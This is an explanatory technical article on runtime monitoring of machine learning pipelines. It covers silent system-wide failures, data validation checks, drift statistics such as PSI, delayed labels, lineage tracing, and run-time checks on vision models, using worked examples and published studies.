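# Runtime monitoring of machine learning pipelines: detecting and explaining system-wide failures

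## How deployed machine learning systems fail, and what a monitor does

A runtime monitor observes a system in operation and checks whether it is behaving acceptably. Ordinary software has had such monitors for decades. They measure latency (how long a service takes to answer), uptime (the share of the time it is available) and the number of error messages. That is often enough for a payroll program or a web page, but a machine learning system needs further checks because it can keep answering promptly while its answers get worse.

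The model in a machine learning system is a function whose parameters come from data instead of from a programmer. One model takes the details of a loan application and returns a chance of default; another takes a camera image and returns a list of the objects in it. Other software must gather and prepare the model's inputs and run it, and a rule or a person must then turn its output into an action. The pipeline is the whole chain from raw data or sensors, through learned models, to an action. A subsystem is a part of the pipeline with its own inputs and outputs, such as a vision model or a table of prepared data.

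### What surrounds the model

The model is usually a small part of a deployed machine learning system. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and practitioner sources and sorts what people monitor into five layers. The preprocessing layer takes in raw data, validates and joins it, and turns it into features, the input variables a model uses (such as income, age or payments missed last year). The inference layer covers the path from a prepared input to the model's output, including the choice of model version. Some systems also have an agentic layer, in which a language model plans a task and carries it out over several steps, calling tools such as a search engine. The serving infrastructure is the computers, networks and storage that the other layers run on. In the application and business layer, the model's output is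 used to make a decision, such as refusing a loan or blocking a visitor, that leaves someone better or worse off.

The last layer, the hand-written decision rules, is easy to underrate. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, e-commerce and other industries. One participant from a bank guessed that the team had about a hundred such rules for every model. Each of those rules can be wrong too. The software can accept a mistaken setting as valid and still produce an action that makes no sense.

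None of the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed covers all five layers, and only eight cover four. The count slightly understates coverage for older kinds of system, since a loan model, for example, has no agentic layer to monitor. But coverage of only one or two layers is common, and most of it is at the inference layer. A fault that starts in another layer may appear there only as a hard-to-explain change in the metrics.

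A self-driving car carries cameras, LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with pulses of laser light), a learned vision model that labels what the cameras record, and software that combines the results and plans the car's movement. The sensors can give conflicting readings of the same patch of road, and the car has only moments to resolve the conflict. *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (Gilpin, 2020), an MIT doctoral thesis, traces a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian to an unresolved conflict of this kind.

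The other system is a prediction service. A request comes in, the service looks up features that a data pipeline computed earlier, a model returns a score, and a rule turns the score into an action. Banks use such services to approve loans, and shops use them to choose promotions. There is usually time to investigate a failure, but no single decision looks odd, the harm builds up over thousands of decisions, and the true outcome may take months to arrive or never arrive.

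### An empty feature

Take an invented lender whose model predicts default. One feature, *m*, is the number of payments that an applicant missed in the past twelve months. For an applicant whose other features have typical values, the model works out to

chance of default = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 0.8*m*))

and the lender approves anyone who comes out under 10%. An applicant with four missed payments comes out at 55%, so the lender refuses. With no missed payments the same person would come out at about 5% and get the loan.

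One night the credit bureau that supplies the payment records renames a column. The lender's nightly job looks for the old name, finds nothing, and writes an empty value for every customer. A later step replaces empty values with zero. An engineer added that step years ago so that an occasional missing record would not stop the service. Zero is a valid value for this feature, and the best one an applicant can have.

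The next morning the applicant with four missed payments gets a score of 5% and a loan. The service still answers in forty milliseconds. Uptime is 100%, the logs contain no errors, and every number has the right type and is in the right range. But the recorded share of applicants with no missed payments jumps to 100%, and approvals rise from, say, 61% of applications to 70%. A dashboard of latency and uptime includes neither figure. A manager who notices the rise in approvals may well attribute it to the spring advertising campaign, and the defaults that would show otherwise are months away.

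In standard terminology, an error is a wrong output or state inside the system, whether or not it does harm, and a failure is an error that has consequences outside the part where it arose. The false zero in the feature table is an error, and it becomes a failure when it leads the lender to make its first bad loan. Gilpin, who takes these definitions from the IEEE's software engineering literature, gives the example of a program that writes to a memory location one place away from the intended one. This is only an error if nothing else uses that location, but it is a failure if a safety-critical process depends on the value there.

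This failure is silent, meaning that the system makes wrong decisions without crashing or showing an error message. It is also system-wide, meaning that it arises between parts or spreads through them, so inspecting one part does not reveal its cause. An engineer who examines the model, the approval rule or the step that fills in zeros will find each working as written.

Real cases resemble the invented one. A participant in the study by Leest and colleagues described how an upstream team stopped sending one of the features, so it arrived empty. The participant's team was fairly lucky that the number of requests passing through the model fell at the same time, which set off an alarm. Another team found after a few months that one of its own filters had been discarding a quarter of the data.

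A November 2025 outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, shows how the same bad input can cause a visible failure or a silent one, depending on how the surrounding software handles it. A change to database permissions filled a file with duplicate features, and that file fed a model that scores how likely each web request is to come from a bot (Cloudflare, 2025). The company was running two versions of its traffic software. On the newer version, the file exceeded a limit of 200 features, the software crashed, and visitors got error pages. The older version produced no errors but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who had set rules to block bots would have turned away large numbers of legitimate visitors.

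### Why testing and local checks leave the matter open

A test that removed the bureau's column would have exposed the lender's problem. Gilpin presents monitoring as a complement to testing, because nobody can test every way in which a complex machine may fail. Her illustration is a pedestrian who looks both ways before crossing but has not allowed for a meteorite, at lifetime odds of 1 in 1,600,000. The number of ways in which faults can combine is a better reason to build a monitor than such a rare event. If a pipeline has ten parts and each can only be correct, late or wrong, the pipeline has 3^10, or 59,049, joint conditions, even before considering the order in which things go wrong.

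A test before deployment also covers only the system and the data as they stood that day. The lender's model could have passed every test on Monday, using stored records with the old column name, and the bureau could have renamed the column on Tuesday. According to Naveed and colleagues, the data, the upstream dependencies, the relationships that the model learned, and the application that uses its output all shift after release.

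Running a continuous check on each part of the pipeline helps a good deal. A check on the share of zeros in the missed-payments column would have raised an alarm within a day. But checks that only compare each part with its own specification would have passed the lender's whole pipeline, because the mistake was a mismatch between two steps, where an empty value meant "unknown" in one and a zero meant "none" in the next. Even alarms from good local checks can be hard to interpret. Practitioners told Leest and colleagues that they cannot tell what caused a downstream alarm without upstream measurements, or whether an upstream alarm matters without downstream measurements to compare.

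Faults can also overlap. Users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers in early August 2025. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company could not at first distinguish these complaints from the normal variation in user feedback, and it investigated only when they grew more frequent towards the end of the month. The investigation found three separate bugs, all in the infrastructure around the model. According to the company's account, quoted in InfoQ (2025), each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms and at different rates, so the reports pointed to no single cause.

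### Drift, false alarms and misses

Monitors must often judge drift, a change over time in the statistics of the data or in the relation between inputs and outcomes. If *X* stands for the inputs and *Y* for the outcome, the first kind is a change in P(*X*), the distribution of the inputs. For example, the lender may get younger applicants than it used to. The second kind, called concept drift, is a change in P(*Y* | *X*), the chance of each outcome given the inputs. For example, a recession may make applicants likelier to default even though they look the same as before. Concept drift does more direct damage because what the model learned is no longer true. It is also the property that monitoring covers least. Only two of the 94 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues deal with it, whereas input drift is among the most common subjects. This is probably because one can measure input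 drift immediately but needs the outcomes to measure concept drift.

Input drift alone is poor evidence of failure, because a holiday, a sales campaign and a broken data job can all shift the same feature by the same amount. A monitor that alerts on every shift will therefore raise false alarms, while one that requires stronger evidence will miss some failures.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's cloud incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, either engineers or customers, were the first to report 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. The false alarm rate was 11.0% for generative AI services and 3.8% for the others.

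Moving the threshold at which an alarm sounds normally reduces either misses or false alarms and increases the other. Here both were about three times as high, so a badly placed threshold cannot fully explain the difference. The monitors were apparently measuring the wrong things. Chen and colleagues point out that many of them were adapted from tools for other kinds of cloud service, and that users often reported a model's bad answers themselves. They also note that 45.9% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, so some of the gap may have closed as those services matured. However, 38.3% is a share of known incidents, so it leaves out silent failures that nobody noticed.

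### The jobs of a monitor

A monitor has five jobs. The first is to detect, which means turning measurements into a finding that something may be wrong. The second is to reconcile conflicting evidence by deciding which to believe, such as when the camera's vision model and the LiDAR disagree, or when the check on a feature table passes while the approval rate jumps. The third is to locate the part at fault, which is often not the part where the trouble showed. The fourth is to explain. For Gilpin, an explanation justifies a verdict of "unreasonable" and also describes the causes, context or consequences, and so answers a "why" question. The fifth is to respond by doing something other than the system's normal action. For example, the car brakes, or the lender goes back to last week's table or sends doubtful applications to a person.

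Few existing tools do all five. Naveed and colleagues divide monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. They find that observing, detecting and notifying are largely automatic, while people still do much of the setup, investigation and repair. Their scheme has no separate stage for reconciling. That idea comes from Gilpin's workshop abstract *System-wide Monitoring Architectures with Explanations*, which proposes committees of subsystems, each with its own monitor, and another component that weighs their explanations. Gilpin tested the idea on simulated driving scenes and on driving data with incorrect labels, not on cars in traffic.

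Detecting a failure can take less time than diagnosing it. At Cloudflare, an automated test caught the version of the failure that produced errors three minutes after the first errors reached customers. The engineers then suspected an attack, partly because the system kept recovering and failing again. This happened because a new copy of the file went out every five minutes, and some copies were good. About two hours passed between the automated detection and the point when the team was confident that the file was the trigger and turned to restoring an earlier version.

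The jobs don't always come in this order. A car has to brake before anyone can explain the failure, and engineers on call at Microsoft often undid a recent change first and looked for the defect later. Bugs in code caused 21.5% of the generative AI incidents that Chen and colleagues analysed in depth, but only 7.6% of the fixes were changes to code.

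## Placing checks along the data pipeline

The lender's false zeros crossed six boundaries between the credit bureau and the eventual defaults, and a check at any of them could have raised an alarm. The table below lists the usual checks at each boundary. Leest and colleagues ran seven focus groups in six organisations, and the last column shows how many groups reported recording measurements at that boundary.

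| Boundary | What to record | Usual check | Fault it catches | Groups recording it (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source tables | Column names and types, row counts, empty values | Schema: the expected columns exist and have the expected types | A supplier renames a column or sends half a file | 2 |
| Feature tables | Time of last update, empty values, lowest and highest values | Freshness: the table is less than a day old; range: ages lie between 18 and 100 | A nightly job fails; a distance arrives in kilometres instead of miles | 3 |
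| Inputs served to the model | The same statistics, on the values the model receives | Null rate (the share of empty values); distribution test | A look-up fails while the service is answering a request | 5 |
| Predictions | Distribution of scores | Range: 4% to 6% of cases come out positive | Any upstream fault large enough to move the scores | 6 |
| Actions | Approvals, refusals, blocks | Rate compared with recent weeks | Someone mistypes a threshold or a rule | 4 |
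| Outcomes | Repayments, sales, complaints | Accuracy or business result compared with the expected level | The relation between inputs and outcomes changes | 4 |

A schema check at the source table would have stopped the lender's nightly job before it wrote anything. At the feature table, the result of a null-rate check depends on whether it runs before or after the step that fills in zeros. The null rate is 100% before that step and 0% after it, which looks better than the rate on a normal day. A range check requiring the number of missed payments to be between 0 and 12 also passes after the zeros are filled in, and a freshness check passes because the job ran on time. *Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines*, which describes a checking library from Amazon, warns against careless defaults of this kind.

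A stale table is the reverse case. If the job fails and the service keeps reading last week's values, a distribution test will find little wrong because the distribution hasn't changed, so the freshness check has to catch the fault.

Six of the seven groups named data faults as their main kind of failure, yet only two measured the source tables, where many such faults begin. This is partly because data engineers usually look after the tables while machine learning teams look after the predictions, so the machine learning team's alerts fire far downstream of the cause. The counts may be a little low because they come from what people said in sessions of about an hour, and a data scientist may not mention, or even know about, a check that another department runs.

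### Writing the checks

Engineers often write checks one column at a time, and a production table can have hundreds of columns. Libraries such as Deequ and TensorFlow Data Validation (TFDV) therefore suggest checks automatically. They profile a sample of good data and turn the results into a data unit test, a list of conditions that each new batch must meet. One condition might be that at least 99% of rows contain an email address.

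*PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) argues that a sample of data is not enough for writing checks, because whether something is an error depends on the code that uses it. In the paper's example, a travel company's Deequ test rejects a batch over an unfamiliar country code that every downstream program can handle. The test also passes a batch in which a completed booking has no email address, which crashes the program that sends discount emails. The PrismaDV tool gives a language model the downstream code as well as the sample. The model works out which columns the code uses and what the code assumes about them, then turns those assumptions into checks. *Will This Data Break My Task?* (2026) presents an interactive version that shows each check with the lines of code it is based on.

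The researchers tested the tools on 60 programs and, for each of five datasets, 25 deliberately corrupted batches, which made 1,500 pairs of program and batch. The corruption harmed the program in 673 pairs and was harmless in the other 827.

| Tool | False alarms (of 827) | Misses (of 673) |
|---|---|---|
| Deequ | 693 | 113 |
| TFDV | 475 | 217 |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 112 | 305 |
| PrismaDV with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 276 | 140 |

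With GPT-5, PrismaDV raised about a sixth as many false alarms as Deequ but missed 45% of the harmful batches. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer harmful batches than TFDV. A team more worried about silent failures than false alarms would probably prefer the Gemini version. The comparison is slightly unfair to Deequ, since engineers normally edit its suggestions before using them. A language model also wrote the test programs, and the researchers targeted the errors at assumptions in those programs, so the mix of errors may not resemble that of a real pipeline.

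In *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs*, Glock, Wöß and colleagues (2026) instead generate rules from failures. After a bad row causes trouble, such as an address that leads to a failed delivery, a language model writes candidate rules from that row. Filters then discard rules that do not run, do not catch the row, or duplicate other rules. The rules' average F1 score was 0.66. F1 combines the share of flagged values that are wrong with the share of wrong values that are flagged, and its maximum is 1. Rules for stray text inside a value scored 0.87, while rules for contradictions between columns scored 0.40. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, the rules still caught at least half of the bad rows in four of five datasets.

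Checking each row separately would not have helped the lender, because the only error was the share of zeros in the whole batch.

Evidence from working systems is scarcer. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports a case study at a large technology company, where its method had on average 2.1 times the precision of an earlier one, with precision measured as the share of alarms that point to a real problem. The review by Naveed and colleagues includes 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Only nine of these evaluate it in live production, and 45 offer no formal evaluation.

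### A drift test with numbers

To find a wrong share, a monitor has to compare the new batch with earlier data. Banks often use the population stability index (PSI) for this. It sorts a feature's values into bins and compares the share of records in each bin before and after:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Every term is zero or positive, so changes in different bins cannot cancel out.

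Say that 60% of the lender's past applicants had no missed payments, 25% had one or two, and 15% had three or more. Suppose also that the lender buys its records from two bureaus, each covering half of the applicants at random, and that only one bureau renames its column. Half of all applicants now get a zero whatever their history, and the shares become 80%, 12.5% and 7.5%. The index is

0.20 × ln(0.80/0.60) + (−0.125) × ln(0.125/0.25) + (−0.075) × ln(0.075/0.15)
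= 0.0575 + 0.0866 + 0.0520 = 0.196

*Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives the usual rule of thumb that a change is very slight below 0.1, minor from 0.1 to 0.2, and significant above 0.2. By this rule the change counts as minor, even though the bureau's records are useless for half of the applicants. Finer bins would not change the total, because every bin above zero has lost the same fraction of its share, one half. A null rate measured one step earlier, before zeros replaced the nulls, would have been 50%.

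The rule of thumb also ignores the size of the batch. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes a proof that a rescaled PSI follows a chi-square distribution in large samples, so the right threshold depends on the number of records and bins. If nothing has changed, the average PSI is roughly

(bins − 1) × (1/old records + 1/new records)

With ten bins, a large reference set and a daily batch of 50, the formula gives an average PSI of about 0.18 by chance alone, just under the alarm threshold of 0.2. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 features and no drift. At that threshold, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with a batch size of 50, on 29 days with 100 and on an average of 1.6 days with 200. The formula gives an average of only 0.09 for a batch size of 100, so it doesn't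 fully explain the 29 days. Nearly empty bins, where the approximation is poor, may account for the rest.

For a lender with 100,000 applicants per period, however, a PSI of 0.196 is thousands of times what chance would produce. The fixed threshold is too low for small batches and much too high for large ones.

### Two hundred tests a day

A significance test takes sample size into account, but running many tests produces many false alarms. A daily test at the 1% level raises a false alarm on one day in a hundred when nothing has changed. A service that tests each of its 200 features daily can therefore expect 200 × 0.01 = 2 false alarms a day, or sixty a month. If the features vary independently, at least one alarm will sound on 1 − 0.99^200 = 87% of days. If a real fault occurs once a month and sets off a single test, only one alarm in 61 comes from a real fault.

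The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. A feature then triggers an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.01/200 = 0.00005, and the chance of any false alarm on a given day is at most 1%. However, a real change in one feature must be larger to trigger an alarm.

The correction does little about very large samples, where even trivial changes are statistically significant. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (K-S) test, a common choice for numerical features, measures the widest gap between two cumulative distributions. With a million records on each side, a gap of 0.23 percentage points is enough for significance at the 1% level. Shankar and Parameswaran (2021), in *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, trained a model on New York taxi rides from January 2020 to predict generous tips and compared each later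 week with the training data. The K-S results were significant from the start, but accuracy began to fall only in late March. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a similar finding from deployed supply-chain models, where every K-S test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in operation.

One team in the study by Leest and colleagues treats a shift as relevant only when several signals move together, such as a feature's null rate and the distribution of predictions. This makes sense because a harmless fluctuation in one feature rarely changes the predictions, whereas the fault at the lender would have changed both the share of zeros and the approval rate on the same morning.

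But a joint rule can miss a fault that affects only a small group of customers, because the overall predictions barely change. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) lists such local failures among the common difficulties of monitoring. Teams can look for them by computing each measurement separately for each country or type of customer, as four of the seven focus groups do. The extra tests again produce more false alarms, since testing 200 features in each of ten customer groups means 2,000 tests and about twenty false alarms a day.

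### When the outcomes come late

All these tests measure only indirectly whether the lender's predictions are still right. To check that directly, the lender needs labels, the true outcomes. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait between a decision and its label the blind period. It lasts days or weeks in card fraud, until customers report charges they did not make, and can last years in clinical work.

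*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows that waiting for labels can delay or prevent the detection of a failure. In its simulation, a classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that were right) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, while monitors on 22 input features gave no reliable sign of the decline. A monitor that measured precision directly fired soon after the decline began if labels were immediate, and several steps late if they took a week. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it did not fire before the simulation ended.

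Teams therefore use proxies, which are measurements available now that tend to change when accuracy does. Solozobov tested a combination of proxies on about 590,000 card transactions, with artificial drift and blind periods of 30 to 180 days. The proxies detected every case in which the inputs changed, but none in which only the relation between inputs and fraud changed.

Better statistics would not have helped. A fixed model computes its scores from its inputs, so if the distribution of inputs stays the same, the distribution of scores does too, and fixed rules then produce the same mix of actions. If a recession causes concept drift of this kind, nothing the lender can measure on the day of the decision will change.

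Some methods try to estimate accuracy without labels. Shankar and Parameswaran suggest sorting cases into buckets and assuming that accuracy within each bucket hasn't changed since training. In their example, a taxi model was right 80% of the time in New York's Financial District and 50% in Midtown. If it now serves 100 rides in the Financial District and 500 in Midtown, its estimated accuracy is (0.8 × 100 + 0.5 × 500)/600 = 55%. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between models as the warning, and reports few false alarms when inputs shift harmlessly. Both methods can help separate harmful input drift from harmless drift. Neither would detect the lender's recession, because it doesn't show up in the inputs.

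The lender would do better to track an outcome that arrives sooner, such as missed first instalments, which are known after a month. They are an imperfect guide to default, but they depend on how borrowers actually behave.

### Outcomes that the system hides

Other outcomes never arrive, because the system's action prevents them. The lender finds out whether an approved applicant repays, but not whether a refused applicant would have. Stripe, a payments company, has the same problem with card fraud, because no customer can dispute a payment that its model blocked. In a talk on such a model, transcribed by InfoQ, the speaker notes that the validation data is already two months old when the model goes live. A shop then complains that the model is blocking known good customers. The payments that went through can't show whether Stripe should raise the blocking score from 50 to 70, because all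 of them scored below 50.

*Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* (Manapat) recommends that a production system make every prediction but not act on a small random share of them. Suppose the lender refuses 3,900 of 10,000 applications in a month. It lends anyway to a random 2% of the refused applicants, or 78 people, and 20 of them default. Each of the 78 represents 50 refused applicants, so about 1,000 of the 3,900, or 26%, would have defaulted.

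That estimate comes from only 78 loans, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 35%. The lender made twenty bad loans to get the estimate, but it also gained training data that its past refusals had not distorted. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers who investigate only the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong pattern of fraud. It proposes choosing claims at random, with probability proportional to their predicted chance of fraud, so that most investigations still go to likely cases.

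Two of the seven focus groups withhold action on part of their traffic in this way. Two others said regulation or business risk ruled it out, and one of those two asks affected customers afterwards whether the intervention was appropriate.

### Connecting the records

When an alarm fires on predictions or outcomes, engineers search upstream for the cause. Lineage, the record of which data, code and settings produced a given output, speeds up this search. Only two of the seven groups had graphs of how data flows from source tables to features. Tools such as dbt and Luigi, which run the data jobs, generated these graphs automatically. One group saw on its graph that the number of samples had dropped, checked each filter in turn, and found the cause.

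Another group had no graph and spent what a participant called "a pretty busy two weeks" on a rise in false positive predictions. The cause was a changed setting at the point where source data entered the pipeline, and its effects had passed through several stages before anyone noticed. This was the team that set alarms on joint signals and withheld action on some traffic, and the only one in the study with an advanced monitoring set-up. It also recorded the version of every configuration, but nobody routinely compared those versions with the jumps in the measurements.

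Shankar and Parameswaran proposed a remedy in 2021. Some platforms at the time offered logging across a whole pipeline, but teams had to rewrite their pipelines to fit the platform. Their "bolt-on" design instead wraps around a team's existing code. An engineer adds a short annotation to the function that runs each step, and the system records the time, inputs, outputs and code version of every run. If one step writes a file called features.csv and another reads it, the system infers that the second depends on the first. To trace a bad prediction, it follows these links backwards. Engineers can also attach checks to run before or after any step. The prototype, mltrace, had early versions of the recording and tracing, but its planned library of ready-made checks had not yet been built.

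The design also includes a way to rank the suspects after a fall in accuracy. For each column, it takes some summary of the data, such as the null rate, and computes how unusual today's value is by that column's own standards:

score = |today's value − recent average| / recent standard deviation

Shankar and Parameswaran describe one use of this, with some details altered for confidentiality. A company's app used about twenty models to recommend content, each taking roughly 10,000 features. A new release of the app broke the sound, people stopped responding to recommendations as they normally did, and accuracy fell. No schema or range check failed, and most of the drift tests raised an alarm on every column, so the engineers couldn't use them to decide where to look. Most columns also had higher scores than usual, but the highest scores were for features such as whether the audio was on and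 how often people pressed the sound button. The engineer on call guessed that the audio was broken and found the faulty change in the release log.

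## Checking one learned component while it runs

The lender's engineers can check a table column by column because each column has a meaning. An age of 400, for example, is wrong whatever the model does with it. A camera image is a grid of perhaps several million numbers, none of which is wrong by itself. A monitor for a car's vision model therefore has to accept or reject outputs on some other basis, within a fraction of a second.

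*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three questions about an input. The first is whether the system is within its operational design domain, the stated conditions under which it is meant to work. The second is whether the input resembles the training data. If it doesn't, it is out-of-distribution. The third is whether this particular model will get the input wrong. If so, the input is out-of-model-scope, even if it resembles the training data.

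Take an invented car meant for city streets in daylight, with a vision model that learned from photographs taken in summer.

| Within the design domain? | Like the training data? | Model right? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | The car turns onto a motorway at night |
| Yes | No | Yes | Low winter sun throws long shadows, but the model still finds the pedestrian |
| Yes | No | No | Someone crosses in a carnival dragon costume and the model finds no person |
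| Yes | Yes | Yes | The model finds a pedestrian on a crossing at noon in July |
| Yes | Yes | No | On a similar crossing in July, the model labels a pedestrian as a signpost |

In this scheme, all the training data lie inside the design domain, because engineers are supposed to collect data that represent it. But when Dario and colleagues used a public set of images for finding runways, only 7,868 of its 12,212 training images (64%) met their stated conditions, and they removed the rest.

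### Rules, image statistics and boxes

A check on the design domain can be a short list of limits. The vision model that Dario and colleagues monitored finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. They set a range for each of six numbers, three describing the aircraft's position and three its attitude (how it tilts and where it points). For example, its distance from the runway must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles, and its roll between −10° and 10°. Satellite positioning and motion sensors would supply these numbers, so the monitor doesn't use the image. An aircraft two miles out with a roll of 14° fails the check, and the system discards the image before it reaches the model. The design domain also requires clear daylight and no fog, but the dataset had no record of the weather, so a foggy approach within all six ranges would pass.

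In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) tested such limits in flight. They flew a drone over an airfield twelve times with a model that detects people on a landing site, using mannequins in place of people. The limits were a height of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of at most 10 metres per second and a camera angle within 10° of vertical. On 587 hand-labelled images from all the flights, the model's precision was 0.74 and its recall, the share of people present that it detected, was 0.51. On the images taken within the limits, precision was 0.96 and recall was 0.87.

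The team deliberately broke the limits by flying at 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45°, so the gap shows that the limits mattered for this model, but not how often an ordinary flight would cross them. Even within the limits, the model missed about one person in eight.

To judge familiarity, Dario and colleagues adopted a method from Torens and colleagues that reduces each image to four numbers between 0 and 1:

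- Brightness is the average grey level divided by 255, the highest possible level.
- Saturation is the average strength of the colours, on the same scale.
- Entropy measures how varied the grey levels are. If *p*(*i*) is the share of pixels with grey level *i*, it is −Σ *p*(*i*) log₂ *p*(*i*), divided by its maximum of 8. An image that is half black and half white comes out at 1/8.
- The edge measure is the share of pixels that exceed a fixed level after a filter has picked out sharp changes between neighbouring pixels.

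The builder computes these numbers for every training image, fits a curve to the values of each property and excludes the most extreme values, such as the outermost 1%. At run time, an image counts as unfamiliar if any of its four numbers falls outside its range. If each range excludes 1% of ordinary images, the four together reject up to 4% of them.

For the last drone flight, the team stuck three layers of clear tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy barely changed, but the edge measure never rose above 0.01, while in the flights within the limits it never fell below 0.1. All four measures describe how an image looks, not what is in it, so a photograph of a deer in the road at noon could easily pass.

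The third kind of check uses the model's internal values. A neural network turns an image into an answer through successive layers of numbers, and in the late layers these numbers tend to be similar for images of the same class. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, built a monitor on this tendency:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the values at a chosen layer, keeping only the images that the network classified correctly.
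2. Within each class, group similar records into clusters.
3. For each cluster, note the lowest and highest value of every neuron. These limits form a box.
4. At run time, take the class that the network predicts and check whether the new image's values fall inside one of that class's boxes. If they do not, reject the prediction.

In the worked example, the layer has two neurons. Four training images of one class give the values (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48), so the box runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. If the network assigns a new image to this class, values of (0.45, 0.50) pass and values of (0.20, 0.40) fail.

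The check took less than a millisecond per image on a laptop. It needs plenty of training data, because a box drawn around a few examples is too tight and causes false alarms. Henzinger and colleagues enlarged every box by 10% for a set of traffic signs with under a thousand images per class. A box can also be too loose, because an input that lands in a corner passes even if it is far from any training example.

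Dario and colleagues applied boxes to each object their detector reported. This method alone cannot reveal a pedestrian the detector missed altogether, because a detector that reports nothing gives no values to compare.

### Confidence, ensembles and conformal prediction

A simpler signal is the model's own confidence. The last step of a classifier converts raw scores into numbers that add up to 1, such as 0.97 for cat and 0.03 for dog. The monitor rejects the input if the highest number is below a threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method is still among the best on standard benchmarks.

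Its weakness is that the scores only divide confidence among the classes the model knows. A cat-and-dog classifier may label a picture of an aeroplane "dog" with a score of 0.99 because the picture happens to contain a feature that separates dogs from cats. Henzinger and colleagues saw this with pictures of clothing, when a network gave near-certain scores to images from a class it had never encountered. They had to set the threshold at 0.9 or 0.99 to reject such images.

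An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task, for instance from different random starting values. Disagreement between them suggests that the training data did not settle the answer. Running five models takes about five times as much computing as running one, which matters in a car, and models that have all learned the same misleading cue will make the same mistake. Li and colleagues argue that a classifier's uncertainty does not measure how unfamiliar an input is, even with ensembles or with larger models and datasets.

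Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a range or a set of answers, and it comes with a guarantee about how often the truth lies inside. Suppose a model *f* estimates the distance to the pedestrian ahead. The engineer sets aside *n* examples with known distances and records the size of the model's error on each. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives the standard rule, which is to sort the errors and take the *k*-th smallest, where

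*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

and α is the share of misses that the engineer will tolerate. If *q* is that error, the range *f*(*x*) ± *q* contains the true distance with a probability of at least 1 − α. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, *k* is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 1.8 metres, an estimate of 20 metres becomes a range from 18.2 to 21.8.

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes how to turn such a range into a monitor by judging safety at the worst point in it. If the car needs 19 metres to stop and the range extends below that, it should brake now, even though the estimate of 20 metres looked safe. A classifier gets a set of labels instead of a range, and *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) flags any input whose set doesn't contain exactly one label.

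When some images are much harder than others, a range of fixed width is wider than necessary for the easy ones. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) varies the width with each input's estimated uncertainty. On three driving datasets, this made the ranges around detected objects narrower, and they contained the true values just as often.

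The guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same mix as the examples set aside, so it can fail under drift. It also holds only on average. The ranges could be right for 91% of the images in a group that makes up 98% of the total, and for only 41% of the remaining 2%, and still meet a target of 90%. If that 2% shows fog at dawn, the car has a serious problem even though the target is met.

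### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Engineers often monitor familiarity in the hope of catching errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that unfamiliarity is a poor stand-in for error, because models succeed on some strange inputs and fail on some familiar ones. If Ω(*x*) is the right answer for an input *x*, the scope of a model *f* is the set

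*D* = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}

and a perfect monitor would reject everything outside this set and nothing inside it. The scope belongs to one model, so a retrained network has a different one.

Whether an input is familiar depends only on the data, and nobody can say exactly where familiar inputs end and unfamiliar ones begin. When Guérin and colleagues brightened test photographs by factors of 2, 3 and 4, the model's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% respectively. A monitor that treats the factor 2 photographs as unfamiliar discards about four correct answers for every error it stops, while one that treats them as familiar lets through errors at about three times the rate for the original photographs.

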